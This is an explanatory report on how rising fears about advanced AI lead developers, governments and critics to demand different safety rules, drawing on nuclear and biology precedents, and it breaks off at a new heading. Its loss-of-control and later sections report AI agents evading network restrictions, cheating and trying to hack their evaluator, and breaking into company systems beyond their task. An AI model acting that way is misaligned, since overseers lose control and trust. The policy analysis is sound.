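# How rising fears about advanced AI lead different groups to demand different safety rules

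## What counts as a safety protocol, and what does it mean for the stakes to rise?

The artificial intelligence (AI) in wide use today relies on general-purpose models, which are programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then write text and computer code, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. A model consists of a huge set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are good. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. Few companies can afford to make one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The best-known frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

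As AI models have improved, fear of them has grown, and so has demand for safety protocols, which are formal procedures meant to reduce the danger from AI. A protocol can be a law, a contract or a company's own written policy, as long as it sets out in advance who must do what. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for different limits within hours of one another. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted independent audits and an enforced wait before a new model is allowed to help build the next one. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wanted a limit on how far machine intelligence may exceed human intelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first such appeal, the United States had passed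 no new law in response.

### The dangers

Four dangers recur in the proposals: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research. Amodei lists them together in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

A model that writes working code can also find flaws in other people's code and help someone break in. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent (a system that acts with little human supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminals and state-linked groups already use such tools, though it is still unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more from them.

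The worry about biological weapons is that a model could guide a novice through laboratory work that used to need an expert. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule this out. It is hard to say how much the difficulty of getting materials and equipment still protects the public.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the abilities for that. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) recount how, between May and July of that year, agents in OpenAI's internal training and testing got round network restrictions, cheated an evaluator, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. OpenAI stopped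 the agents, so the episode does not meet the definition, but a scientific panel set up under the United Nations warned that OpenAI's success in stopping them offers no assurance about more capable systems.

Automated AI research does harm by speeding up the other three. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. When they do this work with no human involvement, it is called recursive self-improvement. The fear is that each model would help build the next before anyone had finished checking it.

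Many harms fall outside these four. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their report to risks at the frontier of capability and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the previous year's edition had covered.

### Five families of protocol

Proposals for dealing with these dangers fall into five categories: security, disclosure, testing, power to block, and pacing. The ideas predate the present alarm. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested an international authority that could inspect and audit AI projects, restrict what they deploy, and set security levels. It also suggested a limit on how fast AI capability may grow each year. Together, these suggestions cover every category except public disclosure.

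Security rules keep unauthorized people from getting a model. Anyone who copies the weights can try to remove the model's safeguards and run it where no one is watching. Anthropic has begun to require that its most sensitive models be trained and run only on computing clusters with tightly restricted access, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It also moved the start of its next model's pre-training, the first large stage of training, from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to protect the weights better. The concern is that a thief could use the model for cyberattacks or to make a weapon.

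Disclosure rules make a developer tell outsiders what it knows. The standard example is California's SB 53, a 2025 law. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, the bill mainly requires large developers to publish their safety policies, disclose risk analyses, report safety incidents within 15 days and respect protections for whistleblowers. Such a rule could bring early signs of lost control to people outside the company, who may interpret them differently. But developers can only disclose what they have noticed. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July.

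Testing rules require someone to find out what a model can do, and how well its safeguards hold, before the public discovers this by accident. In 2025, for example, developers tested whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and added protections when they could not rule this out. The developers made these decisions themselves, but many proposals would add a third-party audit, a check by an outside body. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines the practice as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Most outside assessments at the time relied on public information, and developers had a large say in the timing, scope and publication of the rest. An embedded evaluator goes further and works inside the company with access like an employee's.

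Testing a model doesn't prevent its release, so some people also want a power to block releases. Anthropic's draft federal bill of autumn 2026 would let the US government halt the release of a model that poses an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in damage. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, the threat must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control. This power addresses the danger that a company will release a model it knows is hazardous. Under the draft, the government has to justify stopping a release. Licensing would shift the burden to the company, which would need official approval before training or releasing a model.

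Pacing rules slow the gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one, and Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait on itself, as Mynavi News reports. The wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement and gives human researchers time to study the new model. OpenAI's version uses capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which stricter safeguards are required. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company proposes to set them partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Neither plan would halt development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable".

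### What the stakes consist of

People who say "the stakes are rising" seldom specify which of several things they mean. Perceived stakes are an actor's estimate of the danger, accurate or not, and they have four parts: how large the harm would be, how likely it is, how soon it could happen, and how strong the evidence is.

Two people at Anthropic have described dangers that differ in both timing and severity. In his September essay, Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on stress-testing models, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above ten per cent. Society could recover from the attack Amodei describes, but not from human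 extinction, which may be years away.

Strength of evidence differs from the other parts because it concerns how reliable the estimate is. The law firm Baker Botts observed in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that none of the incidents AI companies had recently disclosed involved damage above $1 billion or widespread deaths. Estimates of catastrophe therefore rest on smaller incidents, tests and argument, and people disagree in good faith about how much can be inferred from these. This creates what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", in which a government may entrench useless rules if it acts early or leave people exposed if it waits for proof. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, had described much the same problem and suggested that companies adopt rough safety commitments early and keep revising them.

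An invented case shows why the parts matter. Ruth and Colin advise the same legislature. Each thinks there is one chance in a hundred, over the next fifteen years, that somebody uses an AI model to make a disease that kills a million people. The usual way to total this up is to multiply probability by size:

0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 expected deaths.

Ruth and Colin have read the same studies, trust them equally, and give the same estimate of the harm AI will do, 10,000. They disagree only about when the first model capable of such help will arrive. Ruth expects it next year, while Colin doesn't expect one for twelve years. Ruth therefore wants the weights guarded and a power to block releases in force before the next one, even if the law is clumsy. Colin thinks a law written now would test for the wrong things, because nobody has designed the models yet. He wants disclosure and money for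 research into better tests, with a blocking power later.

Ruth and Colin could also agree about next year but disagree about the evidence. Ruth thinks the one-in-a-hundred estimate is reliable. Colin thinks it is a guess that a good laboratory trial could change to one in ten or one in a thousand, and he wants the trial done before the law is passed.

If the expected number of deaths stays fixed, size and probability must change together, but the mix still matters. If 10,000 deaths were nearly certain but spread over fifteen years, courts and regulators could learn from the cases as they occurred. With a one-in-a-hundred chance of a million deaths, they would have no cases to learn from until it was too late, which makes stopping in advance look far more attractive.

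Real actors reason this way too. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought the dangers were serious but could not tell what form they would take, so it asked for transparency. He began calling for binding tests and a power to block models after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed what frontier models could do in cyberattacks. He compares today's models to airplanes and accepts that later ones may be more like nuclear material, which would call for stricter rules. Earlier in the year, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) had criticised people who called for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. Someone can object to a lack of evidence and still believe the possible harm is enormous.

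### Who is asking

Frontier developers train the models, and OpenAI and Anthropic earn their revenue by selling access to systems whose weights they keep private. Frontier developers' employees see the unreleased models first, and VandeHei and Allen relay reporting that many at OpenAI and Anthropic believe the strongest can no longer be safely released. Makers of open-weight models let anyone download, run and alter the weights, and large companies support them. Miller (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* that Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta joined more than 20 others in making that request to US policymakers.

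Evaluators, such as the research group METR, examine models and developers from outside or inside the company. They can warn of dangers but have no power to stop a developer. Security agencies guard against foreign states and hackers, and worry first about who might steal a model or use one in an attack. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes proposals from US legislators that range from audits to a "kill switch" to a permanent ban on superintelligence. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants the federal government to have a role in testing.

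Campaigners press all of these groups from outside, and some want a pause, an idea that has circulated since 2023. Researchers concerned with present harms object that rules built around catastrophe miss the damage people already suffer. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out, for example, that AI-powered fraud would not count under Anthropic's draft.

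### Two claims to test

The simpler claim is that higher perceived stakes raise the demand for formal rules. Amodei's account of his own change of mind fits this claim. President Donald Trump's position fits it too, since he called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and dismissed the developers' calls for a slowdown. The claim would be weakened if an actor grew more afraid, on any of the four parts, but asked for no more than before. It would also be weakened if demands rose without any rise in fear, for example because a rival pulled ahead or a rule began to look profitable. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, suspects a motive of this kind. He calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", a set of rules that large companies can afford but startups cannot.

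The other claim is that higher stakes divide actors over which rules to have. The dispute over open-weight models is a possible example. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, urged Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on these models, and Amodei answered that capable ones could help people make biological weapons. But each man's position also suits his company's business. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* notes that open models widen the market for Nvidia's chips, and Anthropic sells closed ones. The dispute therefore cannot show whether fear or revenue explains their disagreement. Better evidence would come from actors whose fears change while their interests stay the same.

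It would count against this claim if everyone who grew more alarmed asked for the same protocol, or if the more worried only wanted stronger versions of what the less worried already accept. At least one case fits the second pattern. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator thezvi is more pessimistic than Amodei but backs his calls for risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and complains mainly that they are too weak.

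## What happened in nuclear physics and biology when research came to seem dangerous?

Physicists and biologists argued over safety protocols long before AI developers did, and enough time has passed to see how those arguments turned out. The three episodes most relevant to AI are the discovery of nuclear fission, the first genetic engineering, and experiments that made bird flu spread between mammals. People who agreed on the basic science still disagreed about whether to publish, whether to keep working, and who should decide.

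### The attempt to keep fission secret

At the end of 1938 researchers found that a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, can split a uranium nucleus in two. This process, called fission, releases energy. If it also releases more than one new neutron, those neutrons can split more nuclei, and so on in a chain reaction that might drive a power station or a bomb.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how he suggested in 1935 that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Britain's leading physicists considered secrecy alien to science. They also thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.

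Szilard tried again in New York in January 1939, when news of fission arrived. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Both men had the same evidence and wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that the reaction would work and taking precautions.

Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris, and said he would cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons. Germany had just invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and Szilard and his friends were now more frightened. They persuaded Fermi to hold back Columbia's papers and proposed a detailed scheme to the Paris team. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish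 who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Prominent British physicists and a competing group in Washington promised support. Niels Bohr went along, though he doubted that a bomb was feasible or that anyone could keep the secret.

Joliot refused to withhold publication. In his April 1939 letter to Szilard, he accepted an agreement in principle, provided that it covered every laboratory able to work on the question, but pointed out that scientific journals and newspapers had already explained the energy that fission could release. Weart adds several other motives. Joliot believed in open science, and he thought industrial power was much closer than a bomb. If others published first, his team might lose the money it needed to develop that power. He also doubted that privately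 circulated papers would stay out of Germany. A mistaken American press report had led the French to believe that the main result was already public.

On 22 April, despite Szilard's campaign to prevent publication, the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

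In 1940, physicists began to censor their own research. The American government had declined to act, and an admiral suggested that the scientists set up whatever censorship they thought necessary. Then two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards making plutonium, without realizing that it could be used in a bomb. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists, which cleared harmless ones for publication and circulated sensitive ones privately. The withheld papers would eventually be published with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their writers' public spirit. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed this six months earlier, but that the country was now essentially on a war footing.

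Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for building a reactor. At Szilard's urging, Columbia kept the measurement secret. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the Columbia measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Secrecy mainly hurt younger physicists who needed publications to make their names. Anderson, for example, held back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Szilard had foreseen this problem and proposed compensating them.

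### Civilian control, with secrecy attached

The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 showed what the atomic bomb could do, and debate in the United States turned to who should run atomic research. The Army helped draft the May-Johnson bill and backed it. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, testified that the bill's proposed commission needed sweeping powers and that only government control could prevent misuse. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records that Fermi, Lawrence and, with some misgivings, J. Robert Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable. Many scientists at the project's Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories objected to it because they saw no case for continuing in peacetime the military control they had tolerated during the war.

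After the scientists lobbied Congress, President Harry Truman dropped the bill. In December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement that created a civilian commission and encouraged the spread of scientific information. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves objected that its security provisions were weak and persuaded a senator to add a military liaison board. A spy case in February 1946 then led Congress to alter the secrecy provisions. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that the final law gave a civilian agency charge of both military and peaceful nuclear development, but late changes added heavy punishments for distributing nuclear secrets. The Army lost command of the research, and the scientists got civilian control but not the openness they had also wanted.

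Physicists' response to the atomic bomb does not fit the simple claim that greater fear produces greater demand for rules. They had accepted total censorship in 1940, when the bomb was still a conjecture. After it destroyed two cities in 1945, many of them resisted secrecy, because the war had ended and secrets would now be controlled by officials who could punish them. Even Szilard and Edward Teller, who had campaigned for secrecy together, later argued strongly for open publication.

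### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

Many of the same scientists also wanted an international body to control atomic energy, because they expected an arms race without one. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, March 1946) set out the most detailed scheme. It is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after the two officials who oversaw it. The report argued that inspection alone would fail, because a national plant making fuel for power stations could be turned to weapons and inspectors would have to guess at the owner's intentions. It therefore proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and do all the dangerous work itself, while countries could do the rest under licence. The authority's plants would be spread across several countries so that no one country would hold them all if the arrangement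 broke down.

This made cheating much easier to recognise. If only the authority may lawfully run a certain kind of plant, an inspector who finds a country running one needs no further evidence of bad faith. But the plan had a serious drawback for the United States. The consultants acknowledged, in the passage reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, that any such plan would probably speed up the loss of the American monopoly, which they thought was inevitable.

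Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States at the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a tougher version in June. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators and said that no country should be able to use its UN Security Council veto to protect itself. Baruch argued that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working.

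Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. National law would set the penalties, and the veto would stay. At the UN Security Council's *Hundred and sixth meeting* (1947), Gromyko complained that the American plan put off a ban indefinitely, until a vast system of controls existed, and served to preserve one country's monopoly. His complaint had some substance, since Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet resources first, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. The Soviet Union would have revealed secrets while the United States gave up little, and Washington could then have abandoned the plan. The Soviet order was equally lopsided, since it required America to disarm before anyone had a reliable way to check on the Soviet Union.

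The Soviet position on inspection softened. In July, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko said the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. In October a Soviet scientific adviser warned Moscow that its stance looked like opposition to verification itself. Cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that by November Stalin had approved a proposal for permanent international inspection. But he had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko later said he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the American government, too, was negotiating only for propaganda.

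At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The United States and the Soviet Union both called the weapon a danger to civilisation, and each asked for the sequence of steps that would keep its own country safest if the other cheated. Any proposal for an international AI agreement must also address who gives up what first.

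### Genetic engineering and the Asilomar conference

Biologists in the 1970s worried about their own experiments rather than an enemy. Early in the decade they learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after a colleague asked what would happen if the bacterium got out. In 1973 other researchers showed an easy way to make bacteria copy foreign DNA, which meant that many laboratories would soon be able to do similar work.

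In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to hold off on two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They admitted they were judging potential risks and had little experimental evidence. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to draw up guidelines and called for an international meeting. As far as anyone could tell, researchers complied.

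The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. About 140 people came, nearly all scientists, along with a few lawyers and a group of journalists. Most participants wanted to resume work but disagreed about the conditions. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted the restrictions lifted, while others wanted clear limits. The lawyers described how courts might hold scientists liable for an accident, which seems to have made the participants take the decision more seriously.

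The participants agreed that containment should match estimated risk. Minimal-risk experiments would need only ordinary precautions, such as wearing laboratory coats and not eating or smoking at the bench. For high-risk experiments, researchers would work behind air locks, in rooms kept at lower pressure than the corridor outside, and shower before leaving. As a further barrier, researchers could use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would matter less. The participants also listed some experiments that nobody should do yet, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that also matched containment to risk.

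The arrangement allowed most of the research to continue, with rules that could be loosened or tightened as estimates of the risk changed. The NIH relaxed its guidelines considerably over the following years when the feared accidents did not happen. But before the conference opened, the organisers had limited the agenda mainly to whether an organism might escape and hurt someone, a question over which experts can claim special authority. They left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, along with the wider debate some people wanted about whether and why to do the research at all.

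### The Cambridge hearings

A debate over recombinant DNA research broke out in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 1976, when Harvard University planned a laboratory for experiments that required fairly strict containment. Two Harvard biologists, George Wald and Ruth Hubbard, opposed doing this work in a crowded city. Mayor Alfred Vellucci called public hearings, where researchers explained their work to councillors and residents in a packed city hall.

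Supporters of the laboratory said the NIH guidelines already made it safe. Opponents questioned the estimates of risk, and residents and councillors also asked why scientists and their funder should decide what risks a city would bear. Councillor David Clem compared the situation to atomic energy, where a single agency had both promoted and regulated the technology. The NIH was in much the same position, since it paid for the research and wrote the rules.

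The council asked for a moratorium of several months on the riskier work and appointed a board of residents, none of whom worked in the field, to study the matter. After months of questioning experts on both sides, the board recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead with safeguards somewhat stricter than the NIH's. The council made this law the next month. The research had been delayed, and Harvard now had to answer to the city as well as its funder, but Wald and Hubbard had failed to keep the work out. Many scientists had feared that the public would ban what it did not understand. The board's recommendation did not support that fear, though this was only one case, in a university city where residents were more likely to accept research.

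### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for people. The natural virus rarely spreads from person to person. The World Health Organization (WHO) had counted fewer than 600 human cases by then, but more than half had been fatal.

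The researchers wanted to publish in full, arguing that health officials could watch for the same mutations in wild viruses and that the results showed a pandemic was possible. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended publishing the general findings without the details needed to repeat the experiments. Critics replied that laboratories tracking the virus needed those details. The government looked for a workable way to send the full papers only to people with good reason to see them, but did not find one. Meanwhile, flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such experiments, which ended up lasting about a year.

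A WHO meeting in February 2012, made up largely of flu specialists, favoured full publication. In March the American board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its position, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and twelve to six to support publishing Fouchier's. The revisions made clearer that Fouchier's ferrets had not died after catching the virus through the air, and most members now thought the data would be less immediately useful to an attacker. Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the organisers had chosen an agenda and speakers that favoured publication. The Dutch government also required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and received the licence. Both papers were published in full that year.

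In 2014 the worry shifted from attackers using published research to laboratories accidentally releasing pathogens. American government laboratories had several accidents, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax. In October the White House paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread between mammals. Researchers now faced limits on funding as well as publication, and several projects stopped. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government began requiring expert review of such proposals before funding them.

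### The danger shaped the rule

People supported secrecy when they could name someone who might misuse the knowledge: Nazi Germany in 1940, Soviet spies in 1946, terrorists in 2011. When they feared an accident, as at Asilomar and in 2014, they asked for containment or for the work to stop, because keeping a paper secret doesn't prevent a laboratory leak. This supports the claim that higher stakes divide people over which rules to have, and suggests that people who are equally afraid can want different protocols because they fear different things. AI raises both worries, since a thief might steal a model and a model might escape its developer's control.

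The danger people feared does not explain who ended up in charge, though. Breit's committee and the Asilomar conference both asked scientists to accept real restrictions but left scientists to decide what was dangerous. Governments took over when they thought national security was at stake. Residents of Cambridge got a say because the city council had legal power over what happened in the city and some local scientists openly disagreed with their colleagues. The people proposing a rule tended to give the decision to an institution they trusted, very often their own.

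### How far the comparison reaches AI

Early nuclear and recombinant DNA research differed greatly from AI in who funded it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note that states funded and controlled early nuclear technology, while private companies develop most AI. In the 1970s, most recombinant DNA work happened in universities that depended on public grants, so the NIH could easily enforce its guidelines by withholding money. It had no such power over private firms, and withholding grants would have little effect on a frontier AI developer funded by investors and customers.

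Verification is also harder for AI. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium, and a nuclear test is visible from abroad, yet the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants still did not trust inspection. Training a frontier model needs very large computing clusters, which inspectors could in principle find, but once the weights exist, a thief can copy them without obtaining any raw material. Breit also had an advantage because nearly all important American physics papers passed through one journal's office, whereas a developer can withhold or release an AI model without sending it to any editor.

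Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that the danger from AI is harder to see than the danger from nuclear weapons. Baruch spoke less than a year after Hiroshima, when his audience already knew that the bomb worked. That shared knowledge was not enough to produce a treaty, so a visible AI disaster might not settle the debate over AI rules either. Their caution about drawing lessons from a single historical episode applies here too, since the biology cases add only a couple more.

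Commercial competition may be the most important difference between these cases and AI, although Joliot did worry about losing the money to develop nuclear power. The scientists who signed the 1974 letter stood to lose mainly a few months and some credit. One of them co-founded Genentech, the first well-known genetic engineering company, but it opened in 1976, after Asilomar. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that publicly funded scientists should settle the rules with the public early, because once corporate scientists dominate a field it is too late. Cambridge is a partial exception, because its ordinance covered companies as well as universities, whether or not they received grants.

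## How have AI developers' demands changed as their models grew more capable?

The physicists and biologists who asked for secrecy or containment mostly stood to lose time and credit. AI developers have revenue, investors and rivals to consider, so the timing of their requests matters when judging their motives. If a developer asks for a stricter rule soon after learning something alarming, and the rule addresses what it learned, fear is a reasonable explanation. If the request comes as the company pulls ahead of its rivals or prepares to sell shares, the motive may be commercial.

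### Anthropic's case for waiting

Dario Amodei has explained Anthropic's requests in a series of essays, so the company's reasoning is easier to follow than anyone else's. Anthropic first asked for transparency. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 most policymakers saw AI as an ordinary consumer technology. Anthropic was more worried, but saw a problem with legislating early.

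If legislators write a safety law before they know what form a danger will take, they will probably require the wrong tests and duties, and companies will fill in forms without examining the real threat. Amodei says Anthropic had this problem with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for matching safeguards to capability. He says requirements that matter very little tend to take up 95% of the effort (presumably a figure of speech), while the policy left out some of the largest dangers. Such mistakes are harder to fix in a law than in a company policy, which is why he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill aimed at catastrophic risks.

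Legislators can write disclosure rules before anyone knows what form the danger will take. Outsiders then use what developers publish to track the danger as it develops, and legislators write narrow rules against it. On these grounds, Anthropic backed SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York in 2025, then SB 315 in Illinois in early 2026, and asked for a similar federal standard. Amodei also opposed a 2025 attempt at preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. He objected, in a November essay quoted by thezvi, that the proposal would have stopped states from regulating AI without creating any federal rules instead.

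Amodei partly concedes the weak point in this argument. He mentions the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Congress can take several years to act, and in June 2026 he judged the first official responses to be at least a year behind the technology. Waiting for a testable danger therefore works only if the first clear evidence comes before a catastrophe. It did for cyberattacks, but the first clear proof that a model can help someone make a pandemic virus might leave much less time.

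In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, quoted by Lawfare, he insists that the search for evidence be honest enough to "turn up evidence of a lack of danger". So in principle, reassuring results should lead him to ask for less, but each of his major requests since then has gone further than the last.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the June request

In spring 2026, the cyberattack abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's own models, convinced Amodei that frontier models could disrupt the financial sector, critical infrastructure and national security. On 10 June he said that transparency was no longer enough. His main new request was that the government block dangerous AI (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

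Amodei modeled his proposal on aviation safety rules. Airplanes are essential to the economy, but a badly designed one can kill a lot of people, so the Federal Aviation Administration requires tests before an aircraft carries passengers. He wanted a qualified outside body to test every AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and the government to be able to block or reverse a release. The tests would cover all four dangers that recur in safety proposals.

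This request covers four dangers, but Mythos Preview, which prompted it, demonstrated only the cyber danger. Amodei wrote of the others only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting on its own may not be far behind. By the standard he had applied in 2024, only cyberattack justified a binding rule. He could answer that tests, unlike a fixed list of safeguards, can reveal whether a danger exists, and that legislators would lose years by adding the other three later. That is a good answer, but people who wanted early legislation had been making much the same argument all along.

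He accepted that stricter, nuclear-style rules might become necessary, perhaps fairly soon. His example is biology, where attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and the worst outcome may be much worse than a cyberattack's. He did not say what the stricter rules would be. He thought that trying to write them in June 2026 would get ahead of the evidence, as testing laws would have done in 2024.

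### The incidents of summer 2026 and the call for pacing

Over the next three months, developers disclosed that their models had accessed computer systems without permission. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably done it. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The evaluator METR published an investigation of the Hugging Face case on 26 August.

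On 12 September Amodei cited that case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* as one of two things that had changed his mind. The other was how much faster AI was advancing now that AI systems did more of the work of building it. The agents' behavior worried him more than the damage at Hugging Face, which was small. They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the program that graded them. He reasoned that a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could do catastrophic damage.

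The forecast depends on whether developers learn to correct such conduct as quickly as models improve. If they do, the next swarm will be stronger but also better behaved. Amodei worries that they won't, because capability is growing faster than the safety work, so his two reasons support each other. He also notes that milder versions of the incident had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic, which gives stronger grounds for slowing a whole industry than one incident at one company would.

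An Anthropic co-founder proposed that each frontier developer admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Because laws take time, he wanted companies to start setting standards voluntarily, according to a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

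Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first called for one, because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time. That year's models could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of serious deception or cyberattacks, so studying them to learn how to control a capable agent would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He believes that if slowing down delayed critical levels of capability by even a year or two, safety researchers could use that time to greatly reduce the danger.

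Extra time has uses besides safety research, however. Amodei says that pacing would give the public time to deliberate, and in June he complained about how slowly governments move. Legislators could have used a delay in 2023 as well. His argument could also justify postponing a slowdown indefinitely, because next year's models will presumably be even more instructive than this year's. He sets a limit by saying that the slowdown must come before models reach those critical levels. But nobody knows exactly where those levels lie, so it is hard to show that September 2026 was the right moment rather than a year earlier or later.

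### Five principles for a law

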